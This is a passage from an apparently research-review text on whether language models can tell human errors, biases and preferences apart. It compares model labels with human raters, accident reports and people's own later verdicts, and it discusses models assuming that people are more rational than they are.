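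Jaidka and Ahmed had also used the same 400 examples to improve their instructions to the model, and they describe the final accuracy as an upper bound. In the first round, the model often flagged comments that described a bias in someone else's reasoning. It also labelled writers as overconfident when they had written "I think" or "probably". The revised instructions ruled out both. A model that labels actions would need similar rules, for instance to avoid labelling a woman as biased for mentioning her brother's gambling.

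Kappa between the model and one rater was lowest, at 0.715, for the affect heuristic, which means letting an emotional reaction replace analysis. Jaidka and Ahmed explain that most of the comments were emotional. The model followed the rule that emotional language alone is not a bias, while the human raters were more inclined to count it. But the other rater's kappa with the model for this bias was 0.959. The disagreement therefore seems to reflect one rater's threshold for counting emotional language as a bias, and doesn't show a general difference between people and models.

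The kappas are high partly because each bias seems to have been present in about half the sample. In the full collection, the model found base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) in only 1.4% of comments. At that rate, the same accuracy would give a much lower kappa.

Nobody appears to have given a language model the physicians' task or compared its bias labels for financial decisions with human raters' labels. It is therefore unclear whether written rules would produce similar agreement about what people do.

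### Errors and deliberate violations in accident reports

Accident investigators routinely separate errors from deliberate rule-breaking when they label actions. A widely used scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has categories for skill-based errors, such as mishandling the controls, for errors of judgment, and for known deviations, where the pilot knowingly breaks a rule. A known deviation can reflect both a preference and a mistake. A pilot who skips a checklist to save time meant to skip it, but did not mean to crash, and may have misjudged the risk.

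Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, tested language models on 100 reports of accidents in small aircraft. The models could assign any of ten labels, which covered the three types of unsafe act above and seven possible contributing conditions, such as poor training.

| Model | Whole set of labels matches the reference | At least one label matches |
|---|---|---|
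| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for this task | 18% | 88% |

Neither column is a good measure of how reliable a single label is. A model could score 100% in the last column by assigning all ten labels to every report. The other column counts a report as a failure if even one of the ten labels is wrong. If a model were right about each label 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole set right in only 11% of reports.

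Other, more informative scores from the same test imply that GPT-5-mini found about 84% of the reference labels, but only 36% of the labels it assigned were in the reference. It gave more than twice as many labels as the reference contained. A model that did this with everyday actions would find far too many mistakes, and a machine relying on it would discard many genuine preferences.

Ahmadi and his co-authors averaged these scores over all ten categories, so the scores do not show how well the models separated errors from known deviations. Known deviations were also rare in the data, and the researchers had GPT-5 write extra examples for training.

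iHuman Lab's *Human Factor Analysis of Helicopter Accidents using Large Language Models* compared models' labels with those of experts and gave some results by category. It scored the models by F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. The models scored close to 0.99 on skill-based errors but did much worse on routine violations, in which a pilot breaks rules out of habit.

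An F1 of 0.99 is less impressive if nearly every accident involves a skill-based error. If 98% of them did, a model that always assigned that label would have an F1 of 0.99 but a kappa of 0. The weakness on routine violations is easier to interpret, because a report that a helicopter was flying too low could describe a pilot who misread the altimeter or one who always flies low. To distinguish the two, the labeller must know what the pilot intended and how often the pilot had flown too low before. A single report may contain neither, and a pilot who broke a rule on purpose has good reason not to mention it.

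The reference labels in accident records can be unreliable too. *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025) compared models, recorded labels and experts on descriptions of road crashes. The labels were types of crash, which should have been easier to agree on than errors or intentions, yet the experts matched the recorded labels only 49% to 67% of the time. The specialized model that best matched the records did so 83.0% of the time and agreed with the experts 81.6% of the time. Another specialized model matched the records 81.4% of the time but agreed with the experts 89.8% of the time. An investigator who chose between these two by their match with the records would have picked the one that agreed less with the experts.

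### Unintended offence

Psychologists test whether people can recognize a faux pas, a remark that unintentionally hurts or embarrasses someone. The actions in these tests are fictional, but the psychologists ask directly whether someone did something by mistake or on purpose.

In the test with Jill's curtains, GPT-4 often said the answer was unclear. Strachan and colleagues then wrote new stories, each in three versions. The remark suggested that the speaker knew the relevant fact in one version, suggested that the speaker did not know it in another, and gave no hint in the third. The researchers asked 900 people and several models whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not. The table shows how often people and GPT-4 declined to choose.

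| What the remark suggested | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker did not know | 4% | 7% |
| No hint | 9% | 47% |
| The speaker knew | 0% | 19% |

GPT-4's other answers changed in the same direction as people's. It answered that the speaker didn't know more often when the remark suggested ignorance than when the story gave no hint, and that the speaker knew more often when the remark suggested knowledge than when there was no hint. GPT-4 therefore distinguished accidental from deliberate insults roughly as people did. LLaMA2-70B did not, since its answers were much the same whether the remark suggested that the speaker knew or gave no hint.

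GPT-4's uncertainty was reasonable in one case but not in the other. When a story gives no hint of whether the speaker knew, "cannot tell" is a reasonable answer, and the 91% of people who chose a side were mostly guessing. A test that used their majority answer as the reference label would penalize GPT-4 for being careful. But when the remark suggested that the speaker knew, none of the 298 human answers expressed uncertainty, while nearly a fifth of GPT-4's did, so GPT-4 would have labelled some deliberate insults "cannot tell".

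GPT-4 did better in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026). The study used an adult version of the test, in English and German, with ten stories that contain a faux pas and ten that do not. In one, Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her. Her friend Sarah spills coffee on a dress and says she was going to wear it to Helen's party. The questions include why Sarah said it, whether she remembered that the party was a surprise, and how Helen felt. GPT-4 scored almost as well as people without autism or similar conditions had in earlier studies.

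This does not mean that GPT-4 had become better at recognizing unintended offence. Holl-Etten and her co-authors published the result in 2026 but collected the answers in November 2023, only months after Strachan and his co-authors first tested GPT-4. The two studies also scored answers differently. Strachan's main score depended entirely on the question of whether the speaker knew, and counted "unclear" as wrong. In the adult test, the equivalent question was worth one point in six, so a model that got it wrong every time could still score 83%.

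The prompts differed too. In pilot tests, GPT usually listed several possible explanations, so Holl-Etten and colleagues worded the final prompts to discourage this. They also recorded words such as "maybe" separately from whether an answer was correct. GPT-4 still used such words in up to 42% of its answers. How much this hedging lowered its score depended on the scoring rules. Both results are for models from 2023, and current ones may give definite answers more often.

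### Scoring each distinction separately

A single kappa for all the labels may not show which distinctions a model and human raters draw the same way. In this invented example, raters and a model label the same 100 actions.

| | Model: error | Model: bias | Model: preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: error | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Raters: bias | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Raters: preference | 3 | 2 | 55 |

The overall kappa is 0.52. If we merge error and bias into "mistake", it rises to 0.79. But for the 35 actions that both the model and the raters label as mistakes, the kappa for error against bias is only 0.03. The model identifies mistakes well but is no better than chance at distinguishing errors from biases. A machine could use these labels to decide which actions not to learn from, but not to predict which mistakes the person will repeat.

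The published comparisons cover only some of these distinctions. The best evidence that models agree with human raters is for telling accidental from deliberate offence when the story contains a clue. Models may also agree with raters about faults in an argument if written rules define each fault, although nobody has shown this with raters who work independently of the model. Models and raters differ in how much evidence they need to call an act deliberate, and models have trouble recognizing habitual rule-breaking.

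No one appears to have tested whether models and human raters agree when telling error from bias, or when judging whether an everyday action was a preference at all. Models and people draw similar inferences from choices, but recognizing what someone wants is different from identifying what went wrong, as with the word puzzle.

To test these distinctions, an investigator could have several raters label each action without seeing the model's answer, each other's answers or the outcome. The actions should include mistakes about as often as they occur in life, and the investigator should report the kappa between raters next to the kappa between the raters and the model. It would also help to keep the raters' split instead of reducing it to a majority. If six out of ten raters call a purchase a mistake, a model that gives "mistake" a probability of 60% matches their judgment better than one that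 gives it 100%, but scoring by majority would count both as correct.

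## Checking the labels against people's own second judgments

Raters and models both judge someone else's action, so they can agree with each other and still be wrong about the person who acted. Testing a model against that person's own later judgment requires records of people reconsidering their own actions, which very few datasets contain.

In the closest study, *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) looked at a very small action, choosing a label for a pair of sentences. They wanted to separate labels people choose by mistake from labels that differ because people reasonably read the sentences in different ways.

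### Judging one's own reasons a month later

In this task, called natural language inference, an annotator assumes that the first sentence is true and decides whether the second must also be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

Four annotators labeled 500 pairs. They could choose more than one label for a pair, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each choice, 1,933 reasons in all. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it upheld their own reason for it.

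In one pair, the price of a newspaper preprint is as low as 5 or 6 cents in the first sentence and as high as $5 in the second. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives only the lowest price. A third chose "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, and the fourth chose "entailment" for a reason that made little sense. When they looked again, the third and fourth annotators rejected their own reasons, so both labels are errors. But two of the other three annotators still accepted the reason for "contradiction", so relying on the majority's judgment would have missed that error.

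More often, people stood by reasons that the other annotators had rejected. For the label "neutral", the other annotators voted down 118 reasons, and their writers stood by 92 of them.

Overall, the annotators upheld 88.6% of their own reasons. If we count each label once per pair, however many people chose it, they gave 878 labels, of which 129 (14.7%) were errors.

### How well GPT-4 found the errors

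Weber-Genzel and her co-authors used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least likely to be an error. They gave GPT-4 each pair of sentences with all the reasons, and it returned the probability that each reason made sense for its label. A label's score was the average of these probabilities across its reasons, and the labels with the lowest scores ranked as most likely to be errors.

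The researchers scored each list in two ways. Precision in the top 100 is the share of the first 100 labels that are errors. Average precision is higher when the errors are nearer the top of the list. To calculate it, the researchers found the share of errors among the labels up to and including each error, then averaged those shares. Suppose a list of ten labels has errors in positions 1, 2 and 10. The shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/10, which average 0.77. If the errors are in positions 1, 5 and 10 instead, the average is 0.57.

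| Method | What it uses | Average precision | Precision in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Datamaps | How readily a small model learns the label in training | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4 | The sentences and the reasons | 31.3 | 46.0 |
| Crowd count | How many of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Annotator count | How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8 | 42.0 |
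| Peer average | Approving votes from the other annotators, averaged over the label's reasons | 42.2 | 46.0 |
| Peer total | The same votes, added up | 46.5 | 47.0 |

GPT-4 nearly matches the best peer measure in the top 100, with 46 errors against 47, but trails it by 15 points in average precision. Part of this gap comes from the order of the list. If GPT-4's 46 errors were spread evenly through its top 100, and the other 83 fell at random through the rest, its average precision would be about 30, close to the actual figure. GPT-4 therefore seems good at picking out a group of suspicious labels, but its ranking may be little help in deciding which of them are worst or which of the remaining labels to check next. The peer total must either put its errors nearer the top or rank the remaining ones much better.

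The definition of an error also favors the peer total. A label that four people chose is an error only if all four reject their own reasons. Even if people rejected 11.4% of their reasons at random, a label with one reason would be an error 11.4% of the time, and a label with two reasons only 1.3% of the time. The number of annotators who chose a label therefore predicts errors well by itself. The peer total reflects this number, because a label with more reasons can collect more votes, but GPT-4's score doesn't, because it is an average over the reasons.

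Weber-Genzel and her colleagues also ranked the labels by annotator count and used each method only to break ties. GPT-4's average precision then rose to 47.4, and the peer total's to 47.8. Much of the human advantage thus came from knowing how many people had made the same choice. An investigator who labels a single action by a single person has no such count. (Datamaps did best as a tie-breaker, with 50.4, though it was poor on its own.)

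GPT-4 wrongly flagged 54 valid labels in its top 100, so discarding all 100 would remove more valid labels than errors. At most 11 of the 54 came from sentence pairs with only one valid label. The rest came from pairs where the annotators had upheld two or more, so GPT-4's false alarms fell mostly on one of several defensible readings. The peer measures had the same weakness. A model that labelled everyday actions this way would tend to call unusual tastes mistakes.

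### How independent the second judgment was

The annotators saw each other's reasons before they judged their own. In one respect this makes their verdicts better evidence. An annotator who reads three good reasons for "neutral" has seen the case against any other label, as Gilboa's test requires, while one who rereads only their own reason may repeat the original oversight.

But some annotators may have changed their judgments because they were outnumbered. The study did not control for this, for example by showing annotators deliberately poor reasons. The peers also read the same reasons as the person whose choice was in question, so a persuasive sentence could change all their verdicts at once. That would raise the peer measures' scores without making the peers better at recognizing mistakes. GPT-4 read the reasons too, but it had not taken part in the first round and did not share the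 annotators' training.

The annotators answered a slightly different question from the one a labelling model has to answer. They judged whether a reason made sense for a label, not whether they would choose the label again. Someone could reject a clumsily worded reason and still want the label. When a label had only one reason, as was common among the errors, rejecting that reason was enough to count the label as an error.

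Whether people rejected their own reasons also depended on how strict they were. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the data and found large differences between annotators and almost none between sentence pairs. Their estimates imply that an average annotator would reject about 7% of their own reasons, one who was a standard deviation stricter about 21%, and one who was a standard deviation more lenient about 2%. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators. GPT-4 was not told who had written each reason, so it could not take strictness into account. A labelling model might do better if it were first given some of the person's earlier verdicts.

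Chew and colleagues also compared ambiguous sentence pairs with clear ones. On ambiguous pairs, the odds that an annotator's label differed from the consensus were about nine times higher, but the odds that annotators rejected their own reasons were about a third lower. The researchers identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves, so part of this pattern may come from how they defined ambiguity. Still, it is a reason not to substitute the majority's label for the person's own verdict when an action is open to interpretation.

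### Models that write and check the reasons

Two rounds of human judgment are expensive. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced both with language models. For each of the 500 sentence pairs, a model generated every distinct reason it could for each label, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each reason supported its label. They counted a label as an error if all its reasons scored below a chosen threshold. They tested four open models, two Llama and two Qwen.

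The models could leave a label without a reason, but they hardly ever did. They wrote reasons for nearly all three labels on each pair, whereas the human annotators had given reasons for 1.76 on average. Separating good labels from bad therefore depended almost entirely on the scoring step.

Zuo and colleagues report a strong overlap between the labels that survived this step and those that the human annotators had upheld. But with the threshold at zero, every label survives, so the models "confirm" almost every label that the humans upheld. Only about half of the surviving labels are then valid by the human standard, because the annotators had upheld 749 of the 1,500 possible labels. It is more useful to measure how much the valid share rises with the threshold, and how many valid labels are lost. As the threshold went up, the valid share generally rose for the larger models, but for the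 smaller ones it began to fall past 0.6. All the models lost valid labels, and the losses became steep at around 0.7.

A suitable threshold depends on the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 0.85 when it judged each reason alone and 0.65 when it judged all its reasons for the sentence pair together. Qwen2.5 7B's average fell from 0.71 to 0.57, and to 0.38 when the prompt also included the other models' reasons. Zuo and her co-authors suggest that a model becomes overconfident when it has no alternatives to compare.

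Lower scores were not always more accurate. Zuo and her co-authors also ranked the labels by score and compared the ranking with the errors that annotators had identified in their own work. Llama 3.3 70B's average precision rose from 18.4 when it judged each reason alone to 26.8 when it saw the reasons from all four models. The other three models did not improve with the added context, and mostly did worse.

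The researchers chose a separate threshold for each model and prompt, from 0.2 to 0.9, based partly on how well it matched the human annotators. For Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold was 0.8 when the model judged each reason alone and 0.2 when it saw the reasons together, so a reason scoring 0.5 would fail under the first prompt and pass under the second. Anyone using a model to label actions likewise has to set the threshold on cases where the person's own verdict is known, then test it on different cases.

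Zuo and her co-authors trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the original human labels, and then on the same labels with the suspected errors removed. The models had to predict how 100 crowdworkers had labelled other sentence pairs. The table shows their F1 scores, where higher is better.

| Labels used for training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All the original labels | 0.58 | 0.62 |
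| Without the labels that their own authors had rejected | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Without the labels that Llama 3.3 70B flagged, using all four models' reasons | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Removing the errors that the model flagged helped more than removing the ones that people had found in their own work. This advantage comes entirely from the labels on which the model disagreed with the annotators, because a model that agreed with them perfectly would have removed exactly the labels they rejected and matched the result in the middle row. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model is better than the annotators at recognizing their mistakes.

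The scores measure how well a crowd's labels are predicted, so removing an unusual label can raise them even if the person who chose it had a good reason and still stands by it. The gain also depends on the measure. The model-cleaned data in the bottom row did slightly worse than the original labels on another measure, which compares the predicted split of the crowd's labels with the actual split.

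These four models are newer than the GPT-4 that Weber-Genzel and her colleagues tested, but none of them matched its scores. Llama 3.3 70B came closest, with an average precision of 26.8 and 31 errors in the top 100. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4 judged the annotators' own reasons, while the newer models judged reasons written by models. A model's reason for a label can be good even if the annotator chose that label by misreading the sentence. Nobody appears to have published results for today's strongest models on the annotators' own reasons, although the data are public and the test would be inexpensive to run.

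### Scientists who take back their own results

Scientists who withdraw a paper because they have found an error in it are judging their own earlier work. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used such papers for a related test of stronger models. They collected papers whose authors had withdrawn them and explained what was wrong. They then gave five models 245 of these papers, without the explanations, and asked for up to five critical problems in each.

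OpenAI's o3 did best. For 48% of the papers, the problems it listed from the PDF file included the one the authors had named. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a separate copy of o3 judged whether a listed problem was the same as the authors', and both had to agree. The score depends heavily on which model does the matching. Gemini alone found a match in 80% of papers, while o3 alone found one in 50%. Gemini sometimes accepted matches that the text did not support, for instance by calling it "extremely likely" that an unnumbered equation was the one the authors had cited by number.

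Newer systems do much better. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could find 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 in a single reading. Their tool, which divides a paper into parts and has the same model examine each closely, found 26. The errors came from SPOT, a collection in which authors or retraction notices had confirmed every error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which describes SPOT, cautions that the papers may also contain errors that were not recorded, so an extra problem on a model's list is not necessarily a false alarm.

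Authors have also judged such flags directly. Google offered the tool to people about to submit papers to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and ICML, a machine learning conference. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered a survey.

| Share of authors who said that | STOC (124 answers) | ICML (733 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| The tool found a significant error in their theory that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
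| Its feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |

Here a model labelled something people had done as a mistake, and those people said whether the model was right. But they read the model's argument before judging, and those who found the tool useful may have been more willing to respond. Jayaram and colleagues also report that the tool sometimes called a correct proof wrong. An author can usually catch that error by checking the proof's steps, but someone who hears a persuasive case against buying a drum kit has nothing similar to check.

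All these cases involve errors in the narrow sense. An invalid proof is invalid whatever its author wanted, so a model can find the flaw without knowing the author's preferences. The withdrawn papers also include no examples of preferences, because every author had admitted an error. The results show that models can often find mistakes that experts later admit, but they don't show that models can tell when an unusual choice was deliberate.

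### Phone use that people regret

Several studies of everyday behavior have collected people's later judgments without asking a language model to predict them. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, recorded a screenshot every five seconds from the phones of 17 people for a week. GPT-4o labelled their social media activity in 34,313 screenshots, such as messaging a friend or looking at recommended posts. At the end of each day, the participants reviewed their screenshots and marked the sessions they regretted.

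The model labelled what participants were doing, and the participants reported how much they regretted it. They most regretted looking at posts and comments recommended by an algorithm. When they opened an app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, and they regretted these sessions slightly more. Guo and colleagues therefore had nearly everything they needed to test a labelling model. They could have given it the person's stated intention and the record of what followed, and asked it to predict whether the person would regret the session.

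Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, predicted regret from phone and smartwatch data, without a language model. Over a week, 21 people rated 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they thought they had spent mattered much more than how long the session lasted. Someone who opens an app for two minutes and looks up half an hour later is more likely to regret it than someone who plans an hour of videos and watches for an hour. A description for a labelling model should therefore include what the person meant to do, preferably as they put it before they started.

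Scores based only on phone data from before a session were higher for the more regretted of two sessions about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding smartwatch data raised this to 74%. Accuracy varied between people and reached 70% for only 5 of the 19 whose watch data were usable. A language model that read a full account of a session should do better, since the account would include what happened during the session, but this has not yet been shown.

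People can feel regret about an action they wouldn't take back. Someone who spent an evening on their phone may regret having so little free time but still have wanted to spend it that way. To turn the ratings into reference labels, an investigator would also have to ask people whether they would do the same again.

Models can also find regret that people have already expressed. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a model marks conversations in which users regret something they did because of a chatbot. It is instructed to require explicit evidence that the chatbot influenced the action, so "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" counts, but a general complaint about bad choices does not. This would be a quick way to collect examples of mistakes, but it would work poorly for preferences, because people rarely return to a chatbot to say they still stand by a choice.

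### When second judgments change for other reasons

A person's judgment can change over time even when the first one was reasonable. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate chatbot answers during their normal browsing, then rate them again after a related email suggested they might have acted on the advice. They collected 71 pairs of ratings, with the two ratings in each pair about 44 hours apart on average.

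The participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 of the 71 cases, and lowered it in 32 of those. Trust was the only one of the five measures with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and with eight participants even that result is tentative. The study does not test the labels directly, because the participants were judging a chatbot's answers rather than their own actions, but it does show how much people's judgments can change in two days.

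Participants' reasons for changing their judgments matter to anyone who wants to use delayed verdicts as reference labels. One participant had confidently relayed a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer applied. This was new information, though the participant might still decide that not checking had been careless. Another consulted several research papers and then raised their ratings of an answer's relevance and accuracy. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight. Investigators can at least ask people why they changed their minds and set aside cases where the reason was something they could not have known earlier.

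### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared a language model's label for an everyday action with the later judgment of the person who did it. A partial test could use existing data. The lottery experiments recorded what people chose and whether they later revised their choice, so a researcher could show a model each choice and the argument against it, then ask for the probability that the person would revise the choice. The phone studies would allow a similar test for regret if the participants agreed to let a model read their records.

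A full test would need new data. Suppose 100 people install a phone app that interrupts them at random moments, 20 times each over two weeks. Each time, they record what they have just done, what they were trying to do and what else they considered, which gives 2,000 actions in total. The timing is random because people asked to choose their own examples will pick memorable blunders. A model and several raters then label each action from its record, before anyone knows how it turned out. The participants never see these labels. A few weeks later, they go through the interview described earlier.

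The investigator should interview some participants a third time to measure how often they repeat their own verdicts. If they do so in only 85% of cases, no model can be expected to match their verdicts much more often than that. It would also help to run the model twice, once with the action alone and once with several of the person's earlier verdicts added. The difference would show how much the model gains from knowing whether this person tends to be strict or lenient.

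The cases where the raters and the person disagree are the most informative. The table gives invented results in which people take back 300 of their 2,000 actions.

| Raters' label | Person's later verdict | Actions | Model says "mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Stands by it | 1,500 | 45 |
| Preference | Takes it back | 120 | 12 |
| Mistake | Stands by it | 200 | 140 |
| Mistake | Takes it back | 180 | 144 |

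This model agrees well with the raters (kappa 0.74) but much less with the people themselves (kappa 0.39). It has learned what looks like a mistake to others. It misses nearly all the mistakes that only the person can recognize, and it flags most of the choices that look odd to others but the person would defend. Of the 341 actions it labels as mistakes, 185 are ones people wanted to take.

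## How a model's assumption that people are rational distorts its labels

When a model agrees with raters but not with the person who acted, the model and the raters may share a wrong assumption about how people decide. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found signs of one such assumption when they tested five models on predicting people's choices and inferring people's preferences from their choices.

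### Predicting which gamble people choose

The choices came from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambling machines. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, gives this example:

- Machine A: a 95% chance of winning $26 and a 5% chance of losing $1
- Machine B: a 95% chance of winning $21 and a 5% chance of winning $23

Machine A has a higher expected value (the average payoff weighted by probability) than machine B, at $24.65 against $21.10. Someone who wants the most money on average takes A, while someone who wants to be certain of winning something takes B.

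Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of these problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked the models which machine a person would choose, sometimes requiring an immediate answer and sometimes asking for step-by-step reasoning first. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with people's choices and with a rule that always picks the machine with the higher expected value.

| Model | Immediate answer: people | Immediate answer: rule | With reasoning: people | With reasoning: rule |
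|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | Not tested | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48. With reasoning, all five models predicted choices closer to the rule than people's choices were, and the two GPT models' predictions followed it almost perfectly. Reasoning brought GPT-4o's predictions somewhat closer to people's choices but much closer to the rule.

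The format of the answers explains part of the gap. With reasoning, each model named one machine per problem, so its answer could not show that 60% of people would choose A. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo for percentages instead, the skew was smaller but remained, with the model's answers correlating at 0.85 with the rule and 0.62 with people.

GPT-4o predicted people's choices better when the prompt said that a monkey was choosing than when it described a man or woman of a certain age. The correlation between its predictions and people's choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63, and the correlation between its predictions and the rule fell from about 0.97 to 0.87.

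The standard prompt makes these results harder to interpret, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". If participants had that goal, their departures from the rule were mistakes, and the models predicted too few mistakes. But if some participants preferred a safe gamble, the prompt gave the wrong goal for them.

The rule can give the wrong answer even for someone who wants only money. According to the prompt, participants received 10% of the result as a bonus and lost nothing if the result was negative. Suppose one machine pays $1 for certain and the other is a coin toss between winning and losing $20. The rule favors the certain dollar because the toss averages zero. But the toss pays an average bonus of $1, while the certain dollar pays a bonus of 10 cents. A labeller that relied on the rule would call choosing the toss a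 mistake.

### Why models agree with raters about preferences

To test how models infer preferences, Liu and colleagues used a task that Alan Jern and colleagues had given to people in 2017. The model reads 47 descriptions of which bag of candy someone took and which they turned down. For each, it judges how strongly the choice suggests that the person likes one kind of candy, such as black. Taking a single black candy over a bag of four other colors suggests a strong liking for black, while taking the only bag on offer suggests nothing.

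When GPT-4o used reasoning, its ranking of the 47 choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. The correlation was 0.87 in a harder version that used electric shocks instead of candy.

Both rankings were also close to those of a standard rational model, in which the probability of choosing bag j depends on the total value U of its contents:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

Suppose each of the other candies is worth 1 to the person. They will take a black candy over the other four about 5% of the time if it is also worth 1, and about 73% of the time if it is worth 5. Someone who loves black candy is therefore about 15 times as likely to take it as someone who values all the candies equally.

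But that inference holds only if the person compared the bags. Someone who grabs the nearest bag without looking is equally likely to take the black candy whether or not they like it. If a rater and a model both assume the person chose carefully, they will wrongly agree that this person loves black candy, and adding raters who make the same assumption will not help.

The experiment does not show that anyone made this error, because nobody checked what the people in the descriptions liked. Other evidence suggests that people expect too much rationality from each other. In 2006, David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people predict that others' choices will be closer to expected value than their own. Liu and colleagues did not collect such predictions for their gambles, so they cannot say whether models overestimate rationality more than people do.

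### Two opposite errors about one insurance purchase

Nobody appears to have tested how a model's assumption that people are rational affects its labels for mistakes. The following example is an inference from the findings above, and its numbers are invented.

A man renting a car pays €60 for damage cover. Without it, he would pay the first €1,000 of any repair, and he has a 2% chance of needing a repair that costs at least that much. If we ignore smaller repairs, the cover returns €20 on average, a third of its price.

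A model that assumes people choose well will infer a preference that makes the purchase sensible. Paying €60 to avoid a 2% chance of a €1,000 bill makes sense if the bill would feel as bad as losing €3,000, so the model concludes that the man dreads unexpected bills and labels the purchase a preference. But if he bought the cover only because he thought he would otherwise be liable for the whole car, the purchase was a mistake, and a machine that learned the false preference might overpay for insurance on his phone and luggage.

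A model that takes expected value as the standard makes the opposite error. It calculates that the cover costs three times its expected payout and labels the purchase a mistake. But if the man knew this and wanted to drive for a week without worrying about scratches, the purchase reflected a preference, and a machine that "corrected" it would leave him without the cover he wanted. As the lottery experiments showed, it is disputed whether caution over small amounts is a mistake, and arithmetic alone cannot settle the dispute.

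Both errors can come from the same assumption that people are rational. When the model doesn't know the man's goal, as in the candy task, it explains a surprising choice by changing its estimate of what he wants. It can't do this if the description gives his goal as money, as the gambling prompt did, so the only explanation left is that he failed. Adding "he was trying to save money" to the description could therefore change the label from preference to mistake.

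When the goal is unknown, the size of the error depends on how often the model expects people to buy things they don't want.

| | Model that assumes people choose well | Model that allows for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of renters who dread surprise bills | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that such a renter buys the cover | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that any other renter buys it | 2% | 30% |
| Probability that a buyer dreads surprise bills | 95% | 56% |

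The models differ only in the third row, which covers purchases made through haste, pressure or misunderstanding. If the second model is right about how often these happen, the first is overconfident, like the pharmacy calculation that left out the habit.

### Whether the finding holds for newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the gamble predictions with the latest models. Researchers have tested which gambles newer models choose themselves, but this is weaker evidence of how those models would predict people's choices. In Liu's experiment, though, the two tasks gave similar results. With reasoning, GPT-4o's answers correlated with the rule at 0.94 when it predicted a person's choice and 0.93 when it made the choice itself.

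In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. It was 0.14 for people, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two kinds of model.

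*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 took 99% of gambles that were better on average than a guaranteed amount and 3% of those that were worse. The older, smaller GPT-4o-mini took 83% and 54%, respectively.

Progress does not make models more rational in every kind of task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models from 2023 and 2024 questions that psychologists had used to demonstrate human biases. One question about preferences has two parts:

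- You have received $1,000. Do you want another $500 for certain, or a coin toss for another $1,000?
- You have received $2,000. Do you want to lose $500 for certain, or toss a coin and perhaps lose $1,000?

Both parts offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 and a coin toss between $1,000 and $2,000. Most people take the $1,500 in the first part and the coin toss in the second. Larger and newer models answered preference questions like this more as people do, but they answered questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the typical human answer to five of the six preference questions and the rational answer to all ten belief questions.

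The preference questions are famous, so the models may have learned the usual human answers from text about them. But *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* found a similar split in an investment experiment, where irrelevant cues changed models' recommendations while their probability estimates stayed close to correct. If models judge other people the same way, they should recognize a misjudged probability as a mistake more easily than a choice that depends on wording, but this has not been tested.

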